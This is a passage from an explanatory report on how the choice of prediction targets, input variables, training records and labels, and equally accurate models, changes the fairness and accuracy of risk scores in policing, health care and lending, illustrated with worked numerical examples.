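A corollary gives a simpler test for a single variable. It assumes that the larger model's prediction is linear in Z, meaning that Ŷ_XZ = f(X) + cZ for some function f and a constant c. If Z changes the predictions at all, dropping it improves prediction of the construct whenever, given X, Z correlates with the target and the construct in opposite directions. (Formally, the signs are those of the two covariances averaged over X. Dropping Z also helps if its average covariance with the construct is zero.)

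The linearity condition holds when the target and all the model's variables are jointly normal, as in the example. It fails if, say, heavier policing raises expected arrests much more for young people than for older people, because c would then depend on age. The full formula still applies in that case.

Opposite signs are a sufficient reason to drop Z, but not a necessary one. Under the same linearity condition, the formula implies that if Z correlates positively with the target, dropping it helps whenever its average covariance with the construct is less than half its average covariance with the target.

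This makes a considerable difference in a more realistic model of arrests, whose equations are in the preprint by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023). Past and future behaviour are related but not identical in this model, arrests have a random component, and neighbourhood affects behaviour with strength β. In their simulations, which set the other three parameters to 0.4, the smaller model, without the neighbourhood variable, predicted behaviour better when β was small. Solving the equations with those values shows that dropping the variable improves prediction for β up to about 0.38, although the correlations have opposite signs only for β below about 0.09.

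Adding the input Z can't hurt on average if the target differs from the construct only by random noise that is independent of all the inputs, because Z then has the same covariance with both. The harm comes from systematic error, such as when police patrols raise arrests in some places.

An analyst can estimate from the records how Z correlates with the target, but not how it correlates with the unrecorded construct. Whether to include a variable therefore depends partly on an assumption about what causes the behaviour or the illness.

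### Arrests and health care

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tried the idea on two datasets. The first covered 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The team trained two models to predict whether a person would be arrested again. The smaller model used age and number of past arrests. The larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a high-policing area, meaning a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

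The researchers used real data on rearrests but simulated future offences, because no one knows who committed crimes without being caught. They assumed that the log-odds of a future offence were −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ, where Z is 1 if the arrest took place in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. Under this formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if the arrest took place outside a high-policing area. If it took place in one, the chance is 31% when ρ is −0.5 and 55% when ρ is +0.5.

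The smaller model had the higher AUROC on the simulated offences when ρ was negative, and the larger model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The study therefore can't show whether a real risk score should include location, since that depends on the unknown value of ρ.

There is evidence that policing distorts arrest records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. But districts with many arrests may also have more crime, and the researchers' definition of a high-policing area doesn't separate heavier policing from more crime. Someone who thinks the arrests mainly reflect more crime has a reason to keep the variable.

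The second dataset came from the care-management study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Both models predicted next year's medical costs, but the larger one used 150 variables and the smaller one used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The models were judged by how many programme places went to patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. With the smaller model, more places went to these patients, and more went to Black patients, at every programme size tested.

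The researchers did not have to invent the outcome in this case, but they used synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. These records approximated the statistical relationships in the originals. The comparison also removed 22 variables at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Past costs are an obvious candidate, because they help to predict future costs partly by identifying people who see doctors often.

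### Why removing race or sex may not remove its influence

The smaller health model left out race along with the other variables, and many developers leave race out for legal reasons. US antidiscrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, where an attribute such as race is used to make a decision, from disparate impact, where a process that looks neutral has disproportionate results. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes how lenders usually try to avoid disparate treatment by building models without protected attributes, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness".

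Removing a protected attribute from the inputs often fails because other variables carry the same information. The literature calls these variables proxies, but this report calls them "stand-in variables" to distinguish them from the proxy targets in the previous section. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) lists postal code, employment history and spending patterns as common stand-ins in credit scoring.

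Suppose a lender used to approve 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, two groups of equal size, and the difference was due only to group. 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city, and everyone else lives in the south. The lender trains a model on its past decisions, with the part of the city where an applicant lives as the only input variable. The model learns that the approval rate was 56% in the north and 44% in the south. If the lender now approves everyone with a predicted rate above 50%, it approves only applicants in the north, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 20 points to 60, even though group was not an input to the model.

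Removing the stand-ins as well can still leave a person's group identifiable, because several variables can reveal it together even when none does so alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) constructs an extreme case with eight people. Each row of this table describes two of them, one qualified and one unqualified.

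| Group | Variable 1 | Variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| A | no | no |
| B | yes | no |
| B | no | yes |

Half of each group has a "yes" for variable 1, and half has a "yes" for variable 2, so neither variable alone is correlated with group. But the two answers match for everyone in group A and for no one in group B, so a rule that accepts people whose answers match would accept all of A and none of B.

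Removing stand-ins can also hurt accuracy. A postal code might reveal an applicant's race but also help predict default. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give each variable one score for its contribution to accuracy and another for its contribution to discrimination. They first score sets of variables, then average how much each variable adds to the sets it could join. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide credit among players. A developer can then remove variables with a high discrimination score and a low accuracy score. The average could still mislead, because the developer will use only one set of variables, and a variable's effect in that set may be far from its average.

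In *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues instead ask people to decide which routes of influence are acceptable. For a loan, people might call the type and duration "admissible", meaning that sex or race is allowed to affect the decision through the applicant's choice of loan. The algorithm then uses statistical tests of independence to find other variables that developers can include without adding further influence from the protected attribute. A faster version tests variables in groups, so the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of variables.

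These tests assume faithfulness, meaning that any independence in the data comes from the causal structure and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Under this assumption, two variables that are each independent of group are also jointly independent of it. In the eight-person example they are not, so the method could miss a combination like that one.

An institution often doesn't know its applicants' race. It may predict race from other variables and check fairness against the prediction, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that fairness towards the predicted attribute doesn't imply fairness towards the true one. For example, suppose 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of residents on four streets of equal size belong to group A, and the rest belong to group B. A lender guesses "A" for everyone on the first two streets and "B" for everyone on the others, then approves everyone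 on the first and third. Half of each guessed group gets a loan, but the true approval rates are 65% for group A and 35% for group B.

The theorem on biased targets helps explain when leaving race out can still be sensible. In the care-management case, a model that predicts cost could use race to lower Black patients' scores further, because their care costs less than that of equally sick White patients. If Black patients' future needs are at least as great as those of White patients with the same recorded health, dropping race should help the model rank patients by need. If the model predicted need instead, race could help it correct for conditions that doctors had failed to record.

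### One variable's effect depends on the others

Lechner and colleagues proved that one generally cannot say whether a variable is fair to use without knowing the other variables. They considered a decision-maker who always uses the most accurate rule available, regardless of fairness. For almost any variable, there is a population in which adding the variable to one set of other variables makes the decisions fairer and adding it to another set makes them less fair. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates.

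The theorem holds under two mild conditions. First, at least two of the variable's values must each occur among both qualified and unqualified people in each group. Second, no combination of the variable's value, group and qualification may match only one person.

The proof constructs the two sets. Suppose each group has 20 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants, and the existing variables identify most of them correctly. But in one batch of 14 applicants, those variables don't distinguish the 10 who are qualified from the 4 who are unqualified, all from group 1, so the most accurate rule accepts the whole batch. A second batch is the same, except that its 4 unqualified applicants belong to group 2. The new variable separates qualified from unqualified applicants in the first batch but has the same value for everyone in the second.

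| Existing variables fail on | False positive rates before (group 1, group 2) | False positive rates after | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only | 20%, 0% | 0%, 0% | falls from 0.20 to 0 |
| Both batches | 20%, 20% | 0%, 20% | rises from 0 to 0.20 |

The new variable corrects the same four mistakes in both cases and raises accuracy by 5 points. But in the second case, those mistakes had offset similar mistakes in the other group. Rules that ban one piece of information can therefore have different effects on different employers or lenders. For example, the effect of "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from using criminal history in hiring, depends on what else an employer knows about applicants.

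This result proves that the effect can reverse, but not how often it does in practice. The effect also depends on the decision-maker's aims. An additional variable can only increase the maximum unfairness that someone who wants to discriminate could achieve. It can also only add options for someone looking for a rule that is both accurate and fair, although finding such a rule may take some work.

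Lechner and colleagues also showed that an institution can't clean its data once and declare it safe for every later use. Whoever cleans the data needs to know which task it is for. Suppose a dataset can predict two different outcomes perfectly, such as loan repayment and insurance claims, and the groups differ in their rate of at least one of them. Then someone can always build a classifier from it that violates equalized odds for one of the two tasks.

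### Testing variable selection on different versions of the data

Earlier research found that training with more variables can improve fairness and that selecting a subset often reduces it. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such findings hold when the data changes slightly. They used six datasets of 297 to 48,842 records: Adult (income), Compas (reoffending), Bank (marketing), Law School, Student and Heart Disease.

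The team first used algorithms that infer a diagram of causes and effects from a dataset. The data usually fit several diagrams. The Adult dataset, for example, fits both a diagram in which sex influences occupation and one in which occupation influences sex. The team generated new datasets from these diagrams and discarded records that were too unlike the originals. It then searched for two generated datasets on which the same practice had effects on fairness that differed as much as possible.

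The practices were dropping the protected attribute and using three standard methods to select the other variables. SelectKBest keeps the highest-scoring variables, and in this study it dropped at most half. SelectFpr keeps those that pass a statistical test at the 5% level. SelectPercentile keeps the top 10%, which leaves only one or two in datasets with as few variables as these.

The team measured fairness by the equal opportunity difference, the gap between groups in true positive rate. (The formula printed in the paper divides by everyone in the group instead of only those with Y = 1, which may be a mistake.) The table shows how much two of the practices changed this gap. A positive number means it grew. The results for generated data come from logistic regression, one of the three kinds of model in the study.

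| Dataset | SelectKBest, original data | SelectKBest, generated data | Dropping race or sex, original data | Dropping race or sex, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | +0.05 | −0.04 to +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| Law School | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| Student | −0.02 | −0.02 to +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| Heart Disease | +0.04 | −0.14 to +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.55 to −0.18 |

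The search found both an improvement and a deterioration for SelectKBest in every row, while accuracy on the generated data changed by no more than 0.01. Dropping race or sex from logistic regression narrowed the gap on all the generated datasets in the table, though by very different amounts. With a support vector machine, dropping race from Compas widened the gap by 0.03 in one generated dataset and narrowed it by 0.01 in the other. SelectFpr was often the steadiest of the selection methods.

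These ranges come from a deliberate search for extremes, so a developer shouldn't expect changes this large from an ordinary update of the data. The Heart Disease results call for particular caution because that dataset has only 297 patients, and the result on its original data lies outside the range for the generated data.

The paper's text and results table also give different figures for Adult and Bank, so neither dataset appears above. In the text, dropping sex from Adult reduced the gap by 0.13 in one generated dataset and increased it by 0.09 in another, but the table gives reductions of 0.01 and 0.47 for logistic regression. In the results for the original data, 13 of the 18 non-zero changes in fairness are listed with an accuracy change of exactly the same size. This looks like a copying error, and it makes it hard to judge how much dropping race or sex reduces accuracy.

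Monjezi and colleagues also changed the share of positive labels, which can shift from one year's data to the next. In the Adult dataset, the share of people earning over $50,000 rose from 30% to 39% between 2015 and 2016. After a shift of this kind, dropping sex from the Heart Disease model no longer reliably narrowed the gap, which changed by between −0.02 and +0.16.

### Variables that contain the future

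Leakage happens when a variable contains information that won't be available when the decision is made. For example, a hospital might want to predict sepsis when patients are admitted, using past records that include a column for whether each patient received antibiotics. Of 1,000 patients in those records, 50 developed sepsis. Antibiotics were given to 45 of them and to 95 of the other 950. A model that flags everyone with a "yes" in that column catches 90% of the sepsis cases in the records and wrongly flags only 10% of the other patients. But at admission the column is empty for every patient, so the model would miss every sepsis case.

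Testing the model on held-back records won't reveal the problem, because those records are just as complete. The developer therefore has to reconstruct what the hospital knew about each patient at the moment of prediction. This requires a reliable time for every entry, which can be hard to get if staff enter or correct information later.

Leakage is harder to spot when the model makes a new prediction every hour. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests, and both the orders and the results enter the record. Later predictions can use these entries, which reflect the doctor's suspicion. They may be accurate, but they come too late to alert her.

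One way to correct for this is to count only the predictions made before the doctor acted. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, to 0.38. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the restriction also changes the balance of positive and negative cases.

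The correction was smaller for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* first reported AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four sites. It then evaluated the model against the time when clinicians recognised sepsis, judged by their orders for antibiotics, lactate and cultures. The AUROCs fell to 0.80, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90, so clinicians' suspicions probably explain only a small part of the model's performance at these hospitals.

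## Choosing the records and their labels

Two teams with the same target and input variables can still train different models, because each team also has to choose its training records. Each model depends on whose records the team uses, which labels are wrong, and sometimes whether one particular person is in the data.

### The Adult dataset

Researchers have tested many fairness methods on the Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 US Census survey and has appeared in hundreds of papers. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed a larger version of the dataset from Census sources and showed how much results depend on that threshold. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women.

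These percentiles distort comparisons of accuracy. A rule that predicts "below $50,000" for everyone is right for 76% of the population, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. It seems to work best for the two groups with the smallest shares of high earners, although it uses no information about individuals. If the threshold were each group's median income, predicting "below the threshold" for everyone would be right half the time in every group.

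Ding and colleagues also built new datasets covering every US state and several years. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen. Fairness changed less over time, staying about the same between 2014 and 2018 while accuracy fell slightly. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a model with a small gap between groups in one state will have a small gap in another, even if the model is new.

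### When more records make a model worse

A hospital with few records can add some from other hospitals to its training data. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) tested whether this helps predict deaths in intensive care, using data from 12 US hospitals. Each hospital contributed 1,500 patient stays for training and 400 for testing.

For hospital 199, a logistic regression trained on its own patients had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three hospitals with the most similar records raised this to 0.855. Adding the three with the least similar records lowered it to 0.826, although the training set was four times as large. The source sentence for these two figures uses "worst" for both sets of hospitals, but the surrounding text makes clear which figure belongs to which set. A mixture of records from all the hospitals left the AUROC at 0.842.

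To measure how different two hospitals were, the team trained a classifier to tell their records apart and used its confidence as the distance between them. This distance had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model trained at one hospital was tested at the other. The correlation is a useful hint, but it leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with the change, so a hospital that chooses partners by comparing demographic summaries may choose badly.

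Overall performance could also improve while results for one group got worse. At hospital 199, adding records from the three similar hospitals raised the AUROC but cut accuracy in the worst-served group from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same approach raised the worst group's accuracy from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues think small groups explain much of the decline at hospital 199, which seems likely with only 400 test patients.

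Adding records can do harm even when they come from a place where the model will be used. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four large collections, treating each collection as a hospital. They trained one model on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both models on images from both hospitals. They measured each model's accuracy for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and took the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital's data reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 settings.

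For example, suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 X-rays. At A, 200 patients have a certain disease, and at B only 20 do. At both hospitals, a particular shadow appears on the X-rays of half the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with the shadow | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Healthy patients with the shadow | 40 | 49 | 89 |
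| Chance of disease, given the shadow | 71% | 17% | 55% |

Suppose a model flags anyone whose chance of disease is above 50%. If it is trained only on A's records, it flags everyone whose image shows a shadow and catches half of the sick patients at each hospital. If B's records are added to the training data, with no other change, a model that can tell which hospital an image came from flags shadows only at A and misses all 20 sick patients at B.

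Its accuracy at B has still risen, from 94.1% to 98%, because it raises 49 fewer false alarms. Someone who counts every mistake equally, and expects disease to stay rare at B, could reasonably prefer this model. Compton and colleagues judge models by their worst group because a missed diagnosis can be fatal. They also call the link between hospital and disease spurious, since it doesn't help identify which of B's patients are sick.

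X-ray models can easily learn which hospital an image came from. A network given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image could tell two collections of X-rays from two others with 99.6% accuracy. Tabular data can also reveal its source, for instance through a billing code that only one hospital uses.

Training on data from a second hospital with little disease could also lower every patient's score, even in a model that can't tell the hospitals apart. To check whether the models were using the hospital, Compton and colleagues compared the patients whom a guess based on hospital alone would get right with the other patients. In 37 of the 47 settings with a decline, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second. A general lowering of scores would not usually produce this pattern, so the shortcut probably explains many of the declines.

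One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the rates match. In the example, that means keeping 80 of B's 980 healthy patients. This kind of balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 settings, but in only 33 of those 45 did the result beat training on one hospital. Among the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped, balancing made things worse in 26, probably because it threw away so many records. Whether a team should add a hospital, or balance the data afterwards, depends on the disease, and it has to test the options on each group of patients. (A team may also leave out a whole subgroup, a choice that belongs with the other pipeline steps discussed later.)

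### How far a few wrong labels can move a prediction

Even a well-chosen set of records contains mistakes. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) ask what a model would have predicted if its training data had been free of errors and social bias. Nobody has that dataset, so they define a set of datasets that could plausibly be it and examine the range of predictions that models trained on them would make.

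One of their examples is a company that uses current salaries to set the pay of new employees. The model sets one candidate's pay at $73,000. If the company believes that discrimination has cut the pay of some women by up to $10,000, it can consider every dataset in which each woman's salary is between its recorded value and $10,000 more. Across the models trained on these datasets, the candidate's pay ranges from $68,000 to $83,000.

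With most kinds of model, finding such a range exactly would take far too long. Linear regression is an exception. Let X be the table of inputs for n training records, y the column of their labels, and x the inputs for a new person. The best-fitting coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the prediction is

ŷ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights z depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so changing label i by δ changes the prediction by exactly zᵢδ, whatever the values of the other labels.

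For example, suppose a lender's model predicts 0.54 for an applicant, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. Past borrowers are labeled 1 if they repaid and 0 if they defaulted. The table lists four past borrowers with large weights.

| Borrower | Weight | Recorded label | Change that lowers the prediction | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.03 | 1 | 1 to 0 | 0.03 |
| Q | 0.02 | 1 | 1 to 0 | 0.02 |
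| R | −0.015 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.015 |
| S | 0.04 | 0 | none | 0 |

If no other borrower's label could lower the prediction by more than 0.01, the worst single error is in P's label. That error would lower the prediction to 0.51, so the applicant would still get the loan if any one label were wrong. But if P's and Q's labels are both wrong, the prediction is 0.49 and the lender refuses.

To find the worst effect of k errors, a computer calculates the possible drop for each record, sorts the drops, and adds up the k largest. Because the effects add, it doesn't need to try every combination of errors, of which there are more than 10²⁰⁰ for 100 errors in 10,000 records. Meyer and colleagues checked 10,000 people in under seven minutes.

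They applied the method to three tasks with two possible answers each: whether a person in Wisconsin earned over $50,000, using data released by Ding and colleagues; whether a lender approved a US mortgage; and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7. The table gives the share of test cases in which some set of label errors could flip the prediction.

| Training labels that may be wrong | Income | Mortgage | Digit |
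|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.25% | 18.6% | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

These figures are worst cases, calculated separately for each person. The errors that would flip one applicant's result differ from those that would flip another's, so no single corrected dataset would change half of the income predictions. Random errors are also unlikely to affect exactly the labels that would flip a result. If each label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that P's and Q's labels were both wrong would be 1 in 10,000. Meyer and colleagues suggest that future work should measure the proportion of plausible datasets that would change a person's result, which would be more useful to a lender.

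Random errors largely cancel, but discrimination biases labels in one direction. The team therefore repeated the analysis with limits on which labels could be wrong and in which direction. In one version, only the labels of a disadvantaged group (Black people or women) could be wrong, and only by being too low. In another, only the labels of the advantaged group could be wrong, and only by being too high. For the same pay gap, the first version treats women as underpaid and the second treats men as overpaid.

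The restrictions made many more predictions safe. When 12% of all the Wisconsin labels could be wrong in any way, some set of errors could flip every prediction. When only Black people's labels could be too low, more than 95% of predictions were safe, but fewer than 2% of the people in that dataset are Black, so fewer than 2% of the labels could change. When only White people's labels could be too high, just over 60% of predictions were safe.

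In four of the five states studied, all but Wisconsin, men's income predictions were safer than women's when any label could be wrong, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Limiting the errors to Black people's labels made predictions slightly safer for Black people and much safer for White people. This makes sense if each prediction depends most on the labels of people with similar inputs, because doubts about Black people's labels would then mostly affect predictions about other Black people. So a group whose past treatment is in question may have the least reliable predictions.

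A developer can reduce the problem by penalising large coefficients during training (ridge regression), which makes predictions less sensitive to individual labels but somewhat less accurate. Meyer and colleagues also suggest sending the unsafe cases to a human reviewer. It would be simpler to give all of these people the more favourable result, but a hospital with 41 places can't do that for everyone.

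### Labels that could have come out differently

A correct label can mislead too. Suppose a borrower with a 20% risk of default loses her job and defaults. The record is accurate, but a borrower like her would have repaid four times out of five. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study how much a model's predictions depend on such luck.

They treat each label as one draw from an underlying probability, and imagine drawing all the labels again for the same people and retraining. A person's "regret" is the variance of the predicted probability across these repetitions. For logistic regression, it is approximately

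Qᵢ = pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)² xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, where H = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)xⱼxⱼᵀ

Here pᵢ is the person's probability and xᵢ their inputs. The matrix H measures how much information the training records carry about each combination of inputs. Regret is high for people with unusual inputs, about whom the records carry little information.

The formula is simple when the data contain two groups that share no inputs and everyone in a group has the same inputs. If a group has n members, each with probability p of the outcome, regret is p(1 − p)/n. Suppose the true default risk is 20% in both groups, but one has 10,000 past borrowers and the other has 100. The standard deviation of the predicted risk, which is the square root of the regret, is 0.4 percentage points in the large group and 4 points in the small one. A lender that rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 25% would almost never reject the large group, but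 would reject the whole small group in about one repetition in ten because of chance differences in who defaulted.

Like other sampling error, this error shrinks as records accumulate, so it remains a problem for a group that has few records. Unlike the errors that Meyer and colleagues studied, it wouldn't be reduced by checking the labels more carefully.

A bank can't make the same loans to the same people again to see what happens, so George and colleagues use the fitted model to simulate new outcomes. They draw new labels at random from its predicted probabilities, retrain, and repeat. They then estimate each person's regret from the spread of the new predictions. This method relies on the first model being roughly right. A model that outputs only 0 or 1 would generate the same labels every time, so the estimated regret would be zero for everyone, even if the model were unreliable.

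The team tested the procedure on three real datasets, replacing the labels with draws from a known model so that they could calculate the true regret. The estimates generally followed the true values, but individual estimates varied a lot. In a bank marketing dataset of about 41,000 people, the procedure usually underestimated regret for a set of people with very high regret. The unusual results in that dataset came from three groups of 14, 16 and 80 people, each with a rare value for one variable. A bank that used the method to find unreliable predictions could therefore miss some of the worst ones.

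The team also estimated regret in 13 million US home loans held by Fannie Mae, a large mortgage company, where the target was whether a borrower ever fell 30 days behind on payments. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, so most borrowers could ignore the problem. The other 2% is still around 260,000 loans, and the highest regret was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have high regret.

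Developers can also use high regret to choose which labels to collect next. In simulations that started with half of the training labels, adding three labels from the people with the highest regret was enough for a breast cancer model to match its performance on the full dataset. The strategy also beat random collection in the bank dataset, but not consistently in a third dataset on sleep apnoea.

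### One person more or less

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, call a model leave-one-out unfair to the extent that adding one person to its training data, or removing one, is likely to change its prediction for someone else. They argue that a fair decision should not depend on such a chance event. They found this instability in deep neural networks trained on real data, including some with small errors on new cases, so good average performance doesn't rule it out.

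In linear regression, removing a record changes the prediction for a new person by exactly −z·r/(1 − h). Here r is the record's label minus the original model's prediction for that record, h is the label's weight in that prediction, and z is the label's weight in the original model's prediction for the new person.

Borrower P in the lending example has a weight of 0.03 and a label of 1. If the model's prediction for P is 0.4 and h is 0.1, removing P lowers the applicant's prediction by 0.03 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.02, from 0.54 to 0.52. This is less than the 0.03 drop from changing P's label to 0. In general, removing a record has the same effect as replacing its label with the value that a model trained on the other records would predict, which is about 0.33 for P.

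Most records matter much less than P. If a linear model includes a constant term, the weights for each prediction add up to 1, so with 10,000 records the average weight is 0.0001. Large weights appear mainly in small datasets and in predictions for unusual people. More flexible models offer less protection against the influence of a single record. A model that copies the outcome of the most similar past borrower puts all its weight on one record, so removing that record can reverse the decision however large the dataset is.

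The choice of records can also change a fairness score without changing the model. In the earlier care-management example, the hospital selected 8 of the 10 high-cost patients in group 1 and 16 of the 20 in group 0, and the equalized odds difference measured against cost was 0. If the two high-cost patients in group 1 who were not selected, 1% of all candidates, had moved away and were missing from the test records, the true positive rate in group 1 would rise from 0.8 to 1. The rate in group 0 would stay at 0.8, and the equalized odds difference would rise to 0.20.

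Developers can't remove this dependence completely, because a model that ignored its training data would be useless. Wherever a hospital sets the cutoff, some patients will be close to it. Black and Fredrikson's objection is strongest when a single record changes the outcome of a case that isn't close to the cutoff, or when a decision is serious and hard to appeal.

### Labels written by language models

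Many teams now have a language model write their labels, especially when the information is in free text. They must also choose the model and the wording of the prompt. These choices can matter even when the resulting labels are nearly identical.

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often patients miss appointments because they lack transport. It takes 500 doctors' notes from each of two clinics and asks a language model whether each note mentions the problem. At each clinic, 100 notes actually do. With prompt 1, the model correctly flags 90 of those 100 notes at each clinic and wrongly flags 8 others. With prompt 2, its answers are the same at clinic 1, but at clinic 2, where doctors use heavy abbreviations, it correctly flags only 60 notes and wrongly flags the same 8.

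| Notes labelled "yes" | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt 1 | 98 | 98 |
| Prompt 2 | 98 | 68 |

The two prompts agree on 970 of the 1,000 notes. With prompt 1, the hospital would conclude that the clinics have the same problem. With prompt 2, it would find a statistically significant difference of 6 percentage points and might send its transport budget to clinic 1. Using a different language model with the same prompt could also change the conclusion.

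If the hospital trained a model on the labels from prompt 2, the model could learn to underrate need at clinic 2, as the care-management algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients. Adding more notes wouldn't fix this, because a language model that misreads one abbreviation will probably misread it every time. Several human readers working separately might make different mistakes. The same concern applies when language models write the preference comparisons used to train other language models.

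An overall accuracy check would miss the problem. Prompt 1 is right on 96.4% of the notes and prompt 2 on 93.4%, so a team that required 90% would accept either. The hospital needs to have people read a random sample from each clinic. In 100 notes from clinic 2, they would find about 20 that mention transport, and prompt 2 would have caught about 12 of them, compared with about 18 at clinic 1.

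## When equally acceptable models disagree about a person

After a team has chosen a target, input variables and records, it can usually still find many models that predict the target about equally well. These models can disagree about individuals, so whether a person gets a place may depend on which model the team happened to deploy.

The set of good models contains every model whose average loss is within a small tolerance, ε, of the best one's:

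{h : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}

Here L is the average loss on the data, and h₀ is the best model, used as the baseline. The team chooses ε, and a larger ε lets in more models. Many papers call this set the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

### Ten applicants for three places

Suppose ten people, a to j, apply for a training course with three places. Only a, c and d would finish it. Three models choose as follows.

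| Applicant | Would finish | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | place | place | place |
| b | no | place | place | – |
| c | yes | place | – | place |
| d | yes | – | place | – |
| e | no | – | – | place |
| f to j | no | – | – | – |

Each model selects two applicants who would finish and one who wouldn't, and rejects one who would. All three therefore classify eight of the ten applicants correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them.

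A decision is stable if every good model makes it. Only a gets a place under every good model, and f to j are refused under every one. The decisions for the other four are "flippable". If another good model replaced Model 1, b and c could lose their places, and d and e could gain one.

Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision changes under at least one model in the set of good models. Here that is 4 of 10 people, or 40%. Some researchers count only the people whom the baseline selects. By that count, ambiguity is 67%, because 2 of the 3 people selected could lose their places.

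Ambiguity counts a person if even one model gives a different prediction, so adding models can raise it but never lower it. Another measure is how often two models picked at random agree about a person. Every pair agrees about applicant a, but only one pair in three agrees about applicant b. The average agreement over the ten applicants is 73%.

### Disagreement within a target and across targets

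In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) compared how much good models disagree when they all predict the same target with how much they disagree when the choice of target can also vary. They studied programmes with a fixed number of places, where a patient's rank decides the outcome. For each patient, they searched for the good models that rank the patient highest and lowest. A patient is flippable if the highest rank earns a place and the lowest doesn't.

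The search uses integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no variables. Each variable records whether another patient scores higher, and the number of yeses plus one is the patient's rank. Running the search for everyone would be slow, but a shortcut settles many cases when the models are linear regressions. After a standard rescaling of the inputs, the gap between two patients' scores can change by at most √ε times the distance between their inputs. If a patient trails another by 0.5 and the gap can change by at most 0.2, the other patient stays ahead under every good model. A patient who is certain to trail at least as many people as there are places can never get a place.

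To bring in several targets, Watson-Daniels and colleagues train one model per target, put the predictions on a common scale, and take a weighted average:

ŷ(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_Kŷ_K(x)

The weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. Public agencies already combine predictions this way. A tool for allocating housing in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adds up the predicted chances that a homeless person will need inpatient mental health care, be booked into jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times.

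The search now varies the weights instead of varying the model for one target. This example with one place shows that trying each target separately isn't enough.

| Patient | Score, cost only | Score, equal weights | Score, conditions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| R | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

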